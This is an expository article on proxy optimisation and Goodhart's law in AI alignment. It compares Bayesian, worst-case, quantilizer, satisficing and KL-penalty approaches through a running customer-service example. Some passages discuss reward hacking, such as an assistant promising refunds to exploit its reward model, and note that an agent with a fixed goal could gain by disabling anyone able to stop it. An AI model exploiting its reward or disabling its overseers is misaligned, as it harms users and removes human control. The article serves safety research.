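Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, argues that many fears about optimising a proxy come from knowledge the developer has left out of the calculation. In *All I know is Goodhart*, he imagines an agent that knows only that the true reward differs from the proxy by an unknown error. If each error is as likely as its negative, the errors cancel on average and the agent should maximise the proxy. This extends the result for normal noise to any symmetric prior.

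People usually know more than that. In Armstrong's example, a factory's owners want nails but count straight pieces of metal. They expect maximising the count to be worse than carrying on as usual. This belief rules out more of the errors on one side than on the other, so the average error is no longer zero and the agent stops maximising the proxy alone. A commenter objected that the agent could find some other extreme policy that the belief does not cover. Armstrong conceded that a single bit of information cannot help much.

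His post *When Goodharting is optimal* describes a robot that can earn reward at the left or the right end of a track, but does not know which end counts. If left is slightly more probable, the robot should go left and stay there. This seems unfair to the other possibility, but someone who cared only about the right end would have agreed to the policy before learning which end was more probable, because moving back and forth wastes time in the middle. Armstrong concludes that developers need not be unduly afraid of maximisation under four conditions:

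- The agent maximises the probability-weighted average of the possible reward functions, not just the most probable one.
- The possible functions include the ideal one, and the prior does not penalise it for being complicated.
- The functions are on comparable scales, so that one that is easy to push to extreme values does not dominate.
- If the ideal function has diminishing returns, the agent's functions have them too.

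He thinks that avoiding a penalty on the ideal function is the hardest of these to ensure.

*Using expected utility for Good(hart)* shows that how an agent's goal describes value greatly affects how it spends its budget. In the paper's example, an agent has a budget of 1,000 to spend on 1,005 variables. It knows five variables that people care about, and it knows that they also care about 100 of the others, but not which 100. If its goal is the average of the five known variables, it spends everything on those. If its goal is the average of all 105 that people care about, it also spends a little on the rest, but almost nothing on the "stiff" variables, which take 40 times as much of the budget to raise.

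Armstrong then makes the goal the lowest of the 105, because losing any one thing that people value might ruin the outcome. The agent now raises all the easy-to-increase variables equally. Once there are about 40 stiff variables, people almost certainly care about at least one of them, so the agent raises those too. It then behaves much like an agent following a worst-case rule, though it is still maximising expected value. The example requires a complete list of candidate variables, which Armstrong acknowledges is a challenge to produce.

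### What the KL coefficient means as Bayesian updating

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains that training with a KL penalty is also a form of Bayesian inference. Bayes' rule multiplies a prior by a likelihood and rescales the result to give a posterior. The best KL-penalised policy is the posterior when the reference policy is the prior and exp(proxy score / β) is the likelihood. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. The penalised objective equals a constant minus β times the policy's KL divergence from this posterior, so the objective is highest when the policy equals the posterior.

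The coefficient β determines how strongly the score counts as evidence. Using a very small β amounts to taking the score as the absolute truth, while a large β produces only a modest update, according to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023).

If a reviewer approved each staff reply with probability proportional to exp(score/β), the approved replies would have the same distribution as the KL-penalised assistant's replies. This reviewer would approve replies that score 10 about 15 times as often as replies that score 9 when β = 0.37, and about 1.7 times as often when β = 1.9. The company could compare these ratios with how often its real reviewers approve replies at each score.

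Korbak and colleagues use this view to explain why the penalty helps even when the reward is perfect. A language model that maximises reward alone ends up producing only the highest-scoring text, or a few tied ones, and loses the original model's variety and fluency. The penalty prevents this by making the target a whole distribution of texts.

However, this prior is over replies, not over the ways the proxy might be wrong. A false promise and an honest reply that both score 10 get the same boost. The Bayesian view therefore does not show that any particular β maximises expected true value. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it offers limited guidance on choosing such settings and does not yet explain why reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during training.

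### Treating the proxy as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assigns probabilities to candidates for the true reward. It treats the proxy reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the environment where the designer tested it. A candidate is probable if the proxy leads to behaviour in that environment that is good by the candidate's standard. Candidates that score behaviour there identically are equally probable, even if one of them is the proxy itself.

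The example in "Inverse Reward Design" is a robot that crosses a grid to reach a target. The designer tests it on a map of dirt and grass, and writes a reward that favours dirt. The deployment map is 5% lava, which the designer forgot about. Because the test map had no lava, any reward or penalty for lava would have produced the same test behaviour. The robot can infer from this that it does not know what lava is worth, and in the experiments the robot learned to avoid lava. This also worked when the robot had no lava detector and saw only 50 raw numbers for each square. It worked less well when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

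The robot was cautious because it drew a sample of plausible reward functions and planned for the worst of them at every step, not because it maximised expected value. If lava is as likely to be worth +10 as −10, its average worth is zero, and a robot that maximises the average drives straight through it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning with the average reward ignores the uncertainty they worked to obtain. Their robot also needed a baseline from which to measure gains and losses, and average behaviour in the test environment worked best. This baseline plays much the same role as a reference policy.

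A robot that plans this way also avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold. A designer who thinks unfamiliar terrain is harmful more often than useful could put that belief in the prior. The expected value of lava would then be negative, and the robot would avoid it just by maximising expected value.

### The worst of the probable cases

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) combines a prior with a worst-case rule more systematically. Its idealised agent has a prior over models of the world and updates it with experience. At each step, the agent takes the most probable models, in order, until they cover a chosen share of the total probability, such as 95%. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case reward among those models. A trusted mentor, such as a human, acts in its place when the mentor seems likely to do much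 better, or when the agent's worst-case reward is zero whatever it does.

The agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and the chance that it asks for help falls to zero. Cohen and Hutter also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before, even if nobody can describe the event beforehand. The proof uses a model that matches the real world until the event occurs and then gives zero reward forever. Until the event occurs, the agent's experience fits this model as well as it fits the true one. If the covered share is large enough to include the model, the agent avoids the event or hands over to the mentor.

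The probability of a failure is at most (1 − share covered) / (c × w), where w is the prior probability of the true model and c is the probability of the disaster model relative to the true model. If w is 1 in 100 and c is 1 in 1,000, the agent must cover 99.99999% of its prior to limit the risk to 1%. Letting the mentor act for a long period first can raise w, but c still depends on how the designer set up the prior. The agent also requires far too much computation for any complex set of models, and the theorem applies only if the set includes the true one.

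In the running example, if the company applies only the covering rule, a small change in the share of its prior that it covers can change its choice abruptly. A company that covers 95% considers only evenly spread harm, which has a 96% probability, so it optimises fully, for an expected value of 7.95. A company that covers 97% must also consider concentrated harm, and it chooses q = 0.1. The setting that maximises expected value, q = 0.02, lies between these two choices, but no covered share produces it.

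### Deriving q from the quality of the proxy

Jeremy Gillen's *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* proposes calculating q from a measurement of the proxy's quality. The agent learns a probability distribution over possible true values for each action, instead of a single score. Held-out data then give an upper limit on how surprising the true values are under this distribution, averaged over the reference policy's actions.

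Taylor's argument shows how this limit weakens with optimisation. After the developer adds a constant so that surprise is never negative, quantilizing multiplies average surprise by at most 1/q. Gillen considers every true reward function within this looser limit and chooses the policy with the best worst case over them. A better proxy has a tighter limit, which rules out more reward functions and so justifies more optimisation.

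Gillen's agent learns a probability distribution and uses it to define an uncertainty set. It then applies a worst-case rule over that set rather than maximising the average over the distribution. In the post's toy examples, the best policy was often a quantilizer, but sometimes it also excluded the highest-rated actions because their estimates were too noisy. If the developer instead has a limit on the average absolute error, the best policy is always a quantilizer, with that limit replacing Taylor's k.

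How well this works depends on how tight the limit is. Gillen cites a theoretical limit of about 16% on the error of an image classifier whose actual error was about 1.8%. In the running example, a limit nine times too high would triple q from 0.1 to 0.3. Gillen also expects developers to be tempted to bypass the limit when it makes a system less capable, and warns that the limit gives little information about outcomes unlike any in the data.

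### How fragile is the prior?

A common objection to the Bayesian approach is that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of a rare disaster. The 4% in the running example is a belief about a single reward model, and no amount of ordinary use would show whether it was right.

Even a tenfold error in this probability makes little difference to the expected value. If the evidence supports 4%, a company that believes 0.4% chooses q = 0.006 and one that believes 40% chooses q = 0.063, but both have an expected value of 9.60, only 0.15 points below the best. The loss is larger when a company treats the disaster as practically impossible. If it puts the probability below about 1 in 2,500, it optimises fully and its expected value falls to 7.95. If the harm were in the top 0.01% of replies, at 500 points each, full optimisation would have an expected value of about −10, while q = 0.02 would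 still achieve 9.75. A developer with little confidence in the prior can therefore get most of the benefit by giving severe, concentrated harm a probability of a few per cent and using a quantilizer.

Abram Demski's *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* raises a more general version of the objection. A weighted average of imperfect proxies is itself an imperfect proxy, so strong optimisation may exploit its errors too. A developer can check stated probabilities against results for ordinary scores, but optimisation moves the system towards extreme scores, where there are few results to check. The AI Safety Camp team similarly concluded that maximising expected value is best with the ideal prior, but that a developer has only an approximation of it, and maximising under the approximation brings overoptimisation back. They hoped the problem would be smaller at this level, and suggested quantilizers and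 similar methods as a possible remedy.

### When the true reward is missing from the list

Bayesian updating can shift probability only among the reward functions on the developer's list, so more evidence may not help if the true one is missing. In an example from Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, the value of a world is the sum of its happiness x and its beauty y, and limited resources require 2^x + 2^y to be at most 20. The proxy measures only happiness. If the world starts at x = 3 and y = 3, maximising the proxy reduces beauty to zero and raises happiness to about 4.25, so the total value falls from 6 to about 4.25. A prior over many reward functions would not prevent this if all of them omitted beauty.

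Armstrong agrees that the problem remains when important variables are missing. He replies to Demski by defining the true reward as the output of a specified process for working out what people want. The true reward is then on the list of candidate rewards by definition, provided the list includes everything the process might produce. Demski doubts that people have exact reward functions for such a process to find, and prefers methods that work without a complete list.

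Even a complete list of reward functions may not be enough. Suppose ten are equally probable, and an action is worth 1 point under nine of them and −8 under the tenth. The action's expected value is 0.1, so the agent takes it, although the tenth may be the true one. Demski notes that without further assumptions, a reward function is guaranteed some influence on the outcome only if it has more than half the probability. Armstrong answers that this is true only if value grows roughly in proportion to resources. If losing something important sharply reduces value, as in his example with 1,005 variables, even an improbable reward function has considerable influence when the agent maximises the average.

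### Sets of priors and hidden priors

A company that cannot settle on one prior can use several. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out axioms for a rule that picks the option whose lowest expected value over a set of priors is highest. If the company thinks the chance of concentrated harm is somewhere between 1% and 16%, the lowest expected value is always at 16%, and the rule gives q = 0.04. Narrowing the range to exactly 4% gives the Bayesian answer of 0.02, and widening it to 0% to 100% gives the worst-case answer of 0.1.

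The rule lets the developer admit uncertainty without treating every possibility as certain. But its result depends on the upper end of the range, and someone has to decide that 16% is plausible but 30% isn't.

Defenders of the Bayesian approach reply that worst-case rules also depend on such judgements, but leave them unstated. Among quantilizers, the company would choose q = 0.1 if it were certain that all the harm was in the highest-scoring replies. A company that finds this certainty absurd already has some idea of a more reasonable probability.

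In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong argues that any good reason for using a worst-case rule can be added to the Bayesian calculation, where the developer can weigh it against other gains. Like Anderson and Zachary, he objects that a worst-case rule can give up large gains elsewhere to improve the worst case slightly. He allows that people may be bad at putting all their preferences and biases into a calculation, so the cruder rule could be safer in practice.

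A commenter on the post gave an example where it is right to plan for the worst case. An opponent mines some of a vehicle's possible routes, choosing the positions that would do the most damage. The probability of a mine on each route depends on how the opponent would respond to the driver's strategy, so the driver's best plan is to choose a route at random, with the worst placement in mind. Demski likewise thinks that hostile errors call for randomisation, as in a quantilizer. A reward model's errors do not usually involve an opponent, but they can if customers learn which wording makes the assistant promise a refund.

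## Settling for good enough

A company that cannot say how likely concentrated harm is, or how large k might be, may still know what it needs from its assistant. It can then choose a setting that meets that need. In the mid-1950s the economist Herbert Simon named this approach satisficing, which means choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one.

As Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2010) explain in *What Makes a Good Decision?*, Simon thought that an ideal person with unlimited capacity should maximise, but that real people cannot process enough information to do so. This is a weak reason for restraint in an AI system that can score thousands of drafts with little effort.

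Schwartz and colleagues defend satisficing for a different reason, one that applies even to someone with unlimited capacity. Nobody can attach meaningful probabilities to some uncertainties, and the option that looks best on the available estimates may turn out badly if they are wrong. A developer who optimises a proxy has this problem, because pushing the score higher makes the system more sensitive to the proxy's errors. Stopping at a good enough score leaves a margin for those errors.

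Under robust satisficing, the decision-maker first decides what outcome would be good enough, then picks the option that would produce it under the widest range of conditions. For example, suppose a student who wants to study field biology is comparing a college that has three field biologists with a college that has one. The first college would still be good enough if it lost a field biologist, but the second would not.

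Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion, developed a formal version of settling for good enough, called info-gap decision theory. The analyst starts from a best estimate and considers larger and larger errors in it. An option's robustness is the largest error at which even its worst outcome still meets the requirement. The analyst chooses the most robust option.

### The satisficing solution of the running example

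Write A for the company's aspiration level. A q-quantilizer guarantees a true value of 10 − 5q − k/q, which is at least A as long as

k ≤ q(10 − A − 5q)

The right-hand side is the largest average hidden cost the setting allows. The table shows this limit for three aspiration levels. A dash means the average proxy score is already below the aspiration level.

| q | Average proxy score | Largest k if A = 7 | Largest k if A = 8 | Largest k if A = 9 |
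|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.50 | 0.25 | – | – |
| 0.3 | 8.50 | **0.45** | 0.15 | – |
| 0.2 | 9.00 | 0.40 | **0.20** | 0 |
| 0.1 | 9.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | **0.05** |
| 0.05 | 9.75 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 9.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

With an aspiration of 8, the company should choose q = 0.2, which allows k up to 0.2. With an aspiration of 9, it should choose q = 0.1, which allows k only up to 0.05. A larger q leaves too little room between the average score and the aspiration, and a smaller q multiplies the hidden loss too much. For an aspiration A, the best q is (10 − A)/10 and the largest tolerable k is (10 − A)²/20, so halving the gap between the aspiration and the maximum score cuts the largest tolerable k to a quarter.

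The best setting keeps exactly the replies that score at least A, however the scores are distributed. The tolerated k equals q times the amount by which the kept replies' average score exceeds A. This is the sum, over the kept replies, of each one's reference probability times (its score minus A), so replies that score above A increase k and replies that score below A reduce it. The assistant can therefore draw drafts from the reference policy one at a time and send the first that scores 8 or more, as someone who wanted only to save effort would. This takes five drafts on average.

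Best-of-N tolerates a smaller k. With an aspiration of 8, the best choices are N = 8 and N = 9, which tolerate k up to about 0.11.

### Limiting how fast the value falls

Ben-Haim's version does not cover what happens once the error exceeds the tolerated amount. In 2023 the operations researchers Long, Sim and Zhou published a version that does. Its central quantity is fragility, which *From Optimization to Satisficing* (2026) explains while applying the approach to selling goods to buyers whose valuations are uncertain. The decision must reach its target if the estimated distribution is correct. If the estimate is wrong, the decision may fall short by an amount that grows with the distance between the true distribution and the estimate. Fragility is the largest shortfall per unit of that distance, and the decision-maker minimises it.

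If k measures the distance in the running example, a quantilizer can lose 1/q points for each extra point of k. The company should therefore use the largest q whose average score reaches the target A, which is q = (10 − A)/5. For a target of 8, this gives q = 0.4, twice the info-gap answer.

| k | Guarantee with q = 0.2 | Guarantee with q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.2 | 8.0 | 7.5 |
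| 0.4 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 5.5 |

The setting q = 0.4 reaches the target of 8 only if there is no hidden cost, but it does better than q = 0.2 once k exceeds 0.4. Two companies with the same target can therefore choose different settings, depending on whether they care more about reaching it or about how far they might fall below it.

*Iterative Robust Satisficing* trains neural networks to minimise fragility. The networks performed better on minority groups in the data, with no loss of overall accuracy.

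### Is this the worst-case rule under another name?

The satisficing answers match the worst-case answers, which were also q = 0.2 for k = 0.2 and q = 0.1 for k = 0.05. Sniedovich (2011), in *A classical decision theoretic perspective on worst-case analysis*, explains the match by proving that info-gap robustness is a maximin model, contrary to Ben-Haim's claim. Suppose the company chooses both q and an amount of error to guard against, and an opponent then picks any error up to that amount. The company's payoff is the amount it chose if the true value still reaches the aspiration, and minus infinity if it does not. The maximin choice in this game is the setting that tolerates the most error.

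Ben-Haim (2010) had already accepted part of this. An observer can always describe a robust satisficer as someone who follows the worst-case rule, by assuming that the person believes the error has a suitable limit. But real decision-makers can't adjust their beliefs to suit their requirements. Given the same beliefs, he argues, the two rules may choose differently, as they do in the running example.

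| The company's belief and need | Worst-case rule | Robust satisficing |
|---|---|---|
| k is at most 0.2, and it needs 9 | q = 0.2: guarantees 8.0, and reaches 9 only if k = 0 | q = 0.1: guarantees 7.5, and reaches 9 if k is at most 0.05 |
| k is at most 0.05, and it needs 8 | q = 0.1: guarantees 9.0, and reaches 8 if k is at most 0.15 | q = 0.2: guarantees 8.75, and reaches 8 if k is at most 0.2 |

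Sniedovich's theorem is correct. It shows that robust satisficing offers no new kind of protection, because every setting that rule picks among the quantilizers is the worst-case choice for some k. But the payoff in his game is the amount of error tolerated, while the worst-case rule is usually applied to true value, so the theorem does not show that a company with a given belief about k would choose the same q under both rules.

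The satisficing choice looks sensible in the second row, where the company gives up 0.25 points of guaranteed value in case it has underestimated k. In the first row it is a gamble, because the company optimises harder to meet its high needs even though it fears that the proxy is poor. That makes sense only if falling slightly short of 9 is about as bad as falling far short, for example because a client would cancel the contract either way.

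Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, show that, under typical convexity assumptions, the version based on fragility is also equivalent to worst-case optimisation. In the running example, q = 0.4 is the worst-case answer for k = 0.8. They prefer to compare each decision, at every size of error, with the best worst case achievable at that size. Under the regret rule, this comparison with someone who knows k gave q = 0.1.

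In *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory*, Sniedovich also objects that the robustness model examines only the neighbourhood of the best estimate, so it cannot deal with severe uncertainty, when that estimate may be far from the truth. Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, replies that the errors considered can grow without limit. The larger the tolerance an analyst finds, the farther from the estimate they can be confident.

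The objection matters little in the running example. A higher k can only lower the guarantee, so whatever estimate the company starts from, q = 0.2 tolerates the largest error in k while still meeting an aspiration of 8. The objection would matter more if the company were unsure about several things at once, such as k and the hidden gains from some replies. The answer would then depend on the starting estimate and on how the company compared different kinds of error.

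### Stating a need instead of a bound

Defenders of robust satisficing argue that people often know what they need better than they know how wrong they might be. A firm may know its break-even point, or the law or the firm's stakeholders may set the minimum. *Robust Bayesian Satisficing* (2023) suggests setting the target as a percentage of the best value achievable if the estimated distribution were correct. Ben-Haim recommends worst-case analysis when the analyst can identify a meaningful worst case, and info-gap analysis when the error has no known limit.

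Reward models are a good case for this argument. Kurtz and van Parys call modern machine-learning predictions "wild" because they are often accurate but their provable error bounds are enormous. If the company could prove only that k is at most 5, it would not optimise at all under the worst-case rule, but an aspiration of 8 would still give q = 0.2.

But the company would then know only that it will reach 8 if k is below 0.2, and it would still have to judge whether that is likely. Ben-Haim acknowledges that someone must decide how robust is robust enough. This question about the size of the error is easier than the original one, though. A review of staff replies might convince the company that k is below 0.2 even if it could not agree on an upper limit.

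Ben-Haim also argues that, under certain conditions, the most robust option is the one most likely to succeed, even if nobody knows the probabilities. This is exactly true in the running example when success means guaranteeing a value of 8. Every other q guarantees 8 for a smaller range of k that lies inside the range for q = 0.2, so no other q can be more likely to guarantee 8, whatever the probabilities of different values of k.

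Such reasoning is harder when neither range contains the other. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) examines Robust Decision Making, a method from the research organisation RAND that simulates policies in many possible futures. One study used it to compare carbon taxes and technology subsidies across 1,611 combinations of assumptions. The method's developers call a policy robust if its regret is small over a wide range of futures. Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether this definition relies on hidden probabilities, because someone has to decide which range is wider.

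The running example has the same difficulty. Suppose the company regards a regret of up to 0.5 as small. Regret is then small at q = 0.1 for k from 0 to 0.2, and at q = 0.2 for k from about 0.02 to 0.58. The second range is wider if the company measures k in points. If it measures k in ratios, so that going from 0.01 to 0.1 counts as much as going from 0.1 to 1, the first range is wider because it extends to zero. Choosing between these scales is much like choosing a prior.

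Mogensen and Thorstad also question whether someone who wants robustness needs to satisfice. They cite a rule, proposed by Martin Starr in 1966, for choosing the option that is best under the largest share of all possible probability assignments. Someone who follows this rule seeks robustness without setting an aspiration level.

### Holding some rewards above a threshold

Developers usually care about several qualities, each with its own reward model. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) proposes maximising one of these rewards while keeping the others above set thresholds. In an early test, the paper's harmlessness reward model scored replies from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 judged more than 90% of those scoring at least −12 to be harmless. This supports the idea that higher scores are not always better, since raising a reply's score much above −12 would achieve little.

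The paper's method, SITAlign, works while the model writes. At each step it takes the ten most likely next tokens (words or parts of words) and estimates the final rewards each would lead to. It then shifts probability towards tokens with a high weighted sum of rewards, while a KL penalty keeps the result near the original model. The weight on each secondary reward depends on how hard its threshold is to meet, and falls to zero if the model meets the threshold easily. Finding the exact weights at every step would take too long, so SITAlign approximates them.

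The experiments compared SITAlign with an existing method that maximises a weighted sum of rewards. GPT-4 judged how often each method's replies were at least as good as a baseline model's. On a dataset of safety-related prompts, SITAlign improved this rate by 22.3% for helpfulness while meeting the researchers' threshold of 50% for harmlessness. In a test with a threshold on humour, it improved the helpfulness rate by about 10%.

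The existing method did better on the qualities that SITAlign only kept above a threshold. Part of SITAlign's advantage therefore comes from a different tradeoff. Raising the threshold reduced helpfulness, while the other quality improved slightly and then levelled off.

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves open, for future research, whether satisficing reduces overoptimization. The method avoids pushing the harmlessness score to extremes, but it still maximises the helpfulness score, restrained only by the KL penalty. A developer who distrusts the helpfulness score could reverse the roles by holding that score at an aspiration level and using the remaining freedom to reduce risk.

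### Agents with aspirations

Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) design agents on roughly this principle in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*. They give the agent several measures of what happens and a set of acceptable totals, called the aspiration set. If the task is to buy ten apples or oranges at no more than one euro each, the set contains every combination of ten pieces of fruit that costs at most ten euros. The agent does not try to buy more fruit or to pay as little as possible.

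The agent fulfils an aspiration step by step:

1. It works out which expected totals are still achievable from its current situation, using a few fixed policies to approximate the full range.
2. It picks one candidate action by any criterion the designer likes, and several others that would move the expected total in different directions.
3. It chooses among these at random, with probabilities that put the expected total inside the aspiration set and give the freely chosen action as much weight as possible.
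4. When it sees the result, it calculates a new aspiration set for the rest of the task and repeats the process.

Dima and colleagues prove that the expected total always falls in the aspiration set if the set is achievable and the agent's model of its environment is correct. They also assume that the agent can see its full situation and never returns to an earlier one. Computing time grows only in proportion to the number of possible transitions between situations.

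Many policies can usually fulfil the same aspiration, and Dima and colleagues use safety criteria to choose among them. In the running example, the assistant could average a score of 8 by sending the highest-scoring reply 60% of the time and a reply that scores 5 the rest of the time. It could also do so with q = 0.4, which makes no reply more than 2.5 times as likely as under the reference policy. The first policy is far more exposed to hidden harm from the highest-scoring replies, so the safety criterion has to rule it out.

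### Limits and coefficients

Developers who use a KL penalty can also set a requirement, by fixing a limit on the KL divergence instead of a coefficient. They then maximise the average score among policies within that limit. For each limit that restricts the policy, there is a coefficient β that gives the same policy. This β, called a Lagrange multiplier, is the extra score per nat from raising the limit slightly. In the running example, a limit of 1.4 nats gives the same policy as β = 0.92.

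A target for the average score works similarly. Of all policies that average 8, the one with the smallest KL divergence is the KL-penalised policy with β of about 2.1, and its divergence is 0.62 nats.

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use this relationship for a different problem, protecting agents from small changes to what they observe. Earlier methods added a robustness term to the training objective with a fixed weight, usually found by trial and error. Andam and colleagues instead set a minimum level of robustness. During training, the weight rises when the agent falls below the minimum and falls when the agent meets it. A developer can treat a KL limit the same way, raising β when the measured divergence is above the limit and lowering it when the divergence is below.

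Unlike β, a limit on how far the policy can move from the reference policy does not need adjusting when the scale of the scores changes. If every score doubled, a fixed β of 0.92 would let the policy move 2.1 nats from the reference instead of 1.4, but a limit of 1.4 nats would leave the policy unchanged.

A coefficient is better than a limit when optimisation can raise the score only slightly. Suppose that for some customer questions, every reply scores between 4.9 and 5.1. A limit of 1.4 nats on each question would let the assistant make the highest-scoring replies about 11 times as likely, using the whole limit to gain less than a tenth of a point. With β = 0.92, the policy would hardly change, because the penalty for a larger change would outweigh the extra score.

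A self-adjusting coefficient can be dangerous if it enforces a target score. When the score is below the target, β falls and the system optimises harder. With a target of 9.9, β falls to 0.1 and the best replies become about 100 times as likely. With a target above 10, which no policy can reach, β would keep falling towards zero until nothing restrained the system. *From Optimization to Satisficing* requires the target to be achievable under the estimated distribution. A developer who adjusts β this way also needs a lower limit on it.

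### Reaching the threshold by extreme means

A modest goal does not guarantee modest behaviour, because it specifies how much the agent should achieve but not how. An agent that has to earn a fixed sum of money could still gain by disabling anyone able to stop it, since this would make it more certain to get the money.

In the running example, robust satisficing avoids extreme replies only because of the assumption about k. Suppose the company knows nothing about the average hidden cost and instead considers L, the largest hidden cost that any single reply could have. Full optimisation has an average score of 10, so it reaches an aspiration of 8 for any L up to 2. The setting q = 0.2 has an average score of 9, so it reaches that aspiration only for L up to 1. Robust satisficing with the same aspiration now selects full optimisation, because the same limit L applies to ordinary and extreme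 replies.

A threshold can also hide how badly things go when the system misses it. Suppose the company needs a true value of 9.8 and, as in the prior from the Bayesian solution, there is a 4% chance that the harm is concentrated. Full optimisation and q = 0.02 both reach 9.8 only if the harm is evenly spread, so each has a 96% chance of success. But if the harm is concentrated, q = 0.02 is worth 7.4 and full optimisation is worth −40. A company that counted only its chance of success would have no reason to prefer q = 0.02.

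Mogensen and Thorstad note that the operations researchers Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta recognised the same feature in a robustness measure they proposed in 1972. Using that measure is equivalent to treating all outcomes as equally probable and assigning a value of 1 to every acceptable outcome and 0 to every other. Minimising fragility is safer in this respect because it accounts for the size of the shortfall.

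### Where the threshold comes from

Robust satisficing takes the aspiration level as given. According to *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026), the economist Reinhard Selten acknowledged in 1998 that his theory of how people adjust their aspirations did not explain where their initial aspirations come from. The paper argues that engineers can avoid this problem by building the initial aspirations into an AI agent. The engineers must then decide what those aspirations should be. Mogensen and Thorstad similarly find that Robust Decision Making gives no guidance on how small a regret must be to count as small.

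The choice of aspiration matters as much as the choice of k does under the worst-case rule, because raising the aspiration by one point can halve q.

People also tend to revise their thresholds as they go. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* describes a 2009 study by Rosenfeld and Kraus of 98 software agents that computer science students wrote to solve search and optimisation problems. Many of the agents changed their thresholds during the search. It is a mistake for a developer to raise the threshold because high scores have come easily, since they also come easily when a system exploits the proxy's flaws.

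The company can set its aspiration as an improvement over the reference policy. Staff replies are worth 5 − k on average, so beating them by one point requires a true value of at least 6 − k. The most tolerant setting is then q = 0.55, which meets the requirement for k up to about 1.5. For a two-point improvement, it is q = 0.37, which meets the requirement for k up to about 0.68. The company has to require some improvement, because if it asked only that the assistant be no worse than its staff, the most tolerant setting would be q = 1, which leaves the replies unchanged.

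## Can the proxy's error be measured before deployment?

Each rationale so far depends on a quantity the company does not know, such as k, r or the probability of concentrated harm. If the company could measure true value at every setting, it would choose the setting with the highest value, and most of the disagreement between the rationales would disappear.

In the Bayesian example, hidden harm averages 0.05 points per reply and is either spread evenly across replies or confined to the top-scoring 0.1%. The worst-case rule gives q = 0.1, maximising expected value gives q = 0.02, and the regret rule gives q = 0.05.

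Suppose the company now tries q = 0.02 in a test, and reviewers read 200 drafts before any reach a customer. If the harm is concentrated, about 5% of drafts are harmful, and the chance that 200 drafts include none is below 1 in 10,000. As long as reviewers recognise the harm, the test will almost certainly show whether it is concentrated. All three rules then choose q = 0.1 if reviewers find harm and optimise fully if they don't. Only a satisficer still has a choice of q, because with concentrated harm any value between about 0.03 and 0.37 reaches an aspiration of 8.

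Reviewing 200 ordinary staff replies would have been much less useful, because there was only an 18% chance that even one of them would be harmful. The quantilizer makes concentrated harm 50 times as common, which is dangerous in deployment but makes the harm easier to find in a test.

### Finding the peak with labelled replies

Khalaf and colleagues offer an algorithm, HedgeTune, that uses labelled replies to choose N for best-of-N sampling. It relies on their theorem that true value has at most one turning point as N grows. They state the theorem for any bounded true reward, but it does not hold for all of them. For example, let u be a reply's rank by proxy score, from 0 to 1, and suppose the true reward at rank u is 1.0826u − 1.9223u² + u³. The average true reward then rises until N = 2, falls until N = 10 and rises again.

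A narrower version does hold. The winner's rank is below u with probability u^N, so the rate at which average true value changes with N is

∫ (slope of true value at rank u) × (−log u) × u^N du

The weight on each slope is positive and moves towards the highest ranks as N grows. If the slope changes sign only once, the integral can change sign at most once. The theorem therefore holds when true value changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. A proxy with several flaws may not meet this condition.

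HedgeTune works as follows for best-of-N:

1. Score a sample of the reference policy's replies with both the proxy and the true reward.
2. Replace each proxy score with its rank u.
3. For a candidate N, multiply each true reward by (1 + N·log u)·u^(N−1) and add up the results.
4. Find the N at which this sum is zero, and round it.

Raising N slightly makes replies above rank e^(−1/N) more likely and those below it less likely. For N = 10, that threshold is 0.905. The sum is zero when the gain above the threshold equals the loss below it.

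In a worked example by Khalaf and colleagues, a reply's true reward is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), where u is its rank under the proxy, from 0 to 1. True reward peaks at rank 0.92 and then drops steeply. On a scale where the best reply is worth 1, choosing the proxy's top-ranked reply out of N gives an average true reward that rises from 0.19 at N = 1 to a peak of 0.68 at N = 12 or 13, which HedgeTune found, and then falls to 0.32 at N = 80.

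The sum is also zero at the lowest point of a curve that falls and then recovers, so a developer has to check which kind of point the algorithm has found.

In one of their two experiments, Khalaf and colleagues had a small language model write 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post. The proxy matched the true reward except among the best summaries, where a better summary got a lower score. They compared best-of-N, which picks the highest-scoring of N summaries, with a softer version that favours high scorers without always picking the top one. When the reversal affected only the top 5% of summaries, the softer method with a tuned setting did about 10% better than best-of-N once N reached roughly 50.

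The other experiment was more realistic. It used 800 prompts with 12,600 replies each, a published reward model as the true reward, and much smaller proxies trained on 10,000 to 80,000 of its comparisons. In some runs, a quarter of the training labels were wrong. True reward sometimes rose and then fell, and tuning N or the softer method's setting avoided the fall. With some proxies, true reward fell from the start, so the best choice was not to optimise. With others, it fell or stayed flat at first and rose only at large N. A developer who tested only small values of N would have missed the later rise.

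The same labels can help choose a KL coefficient. Khalaf and colleagues propose best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of replies and returns the highest scorer. When scores are evenly spread, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the KL-penalised policy's at the same average score. A developer can therefore tune best-of-Poisson on sampled replies to find roughly the best coefficient before training anything.

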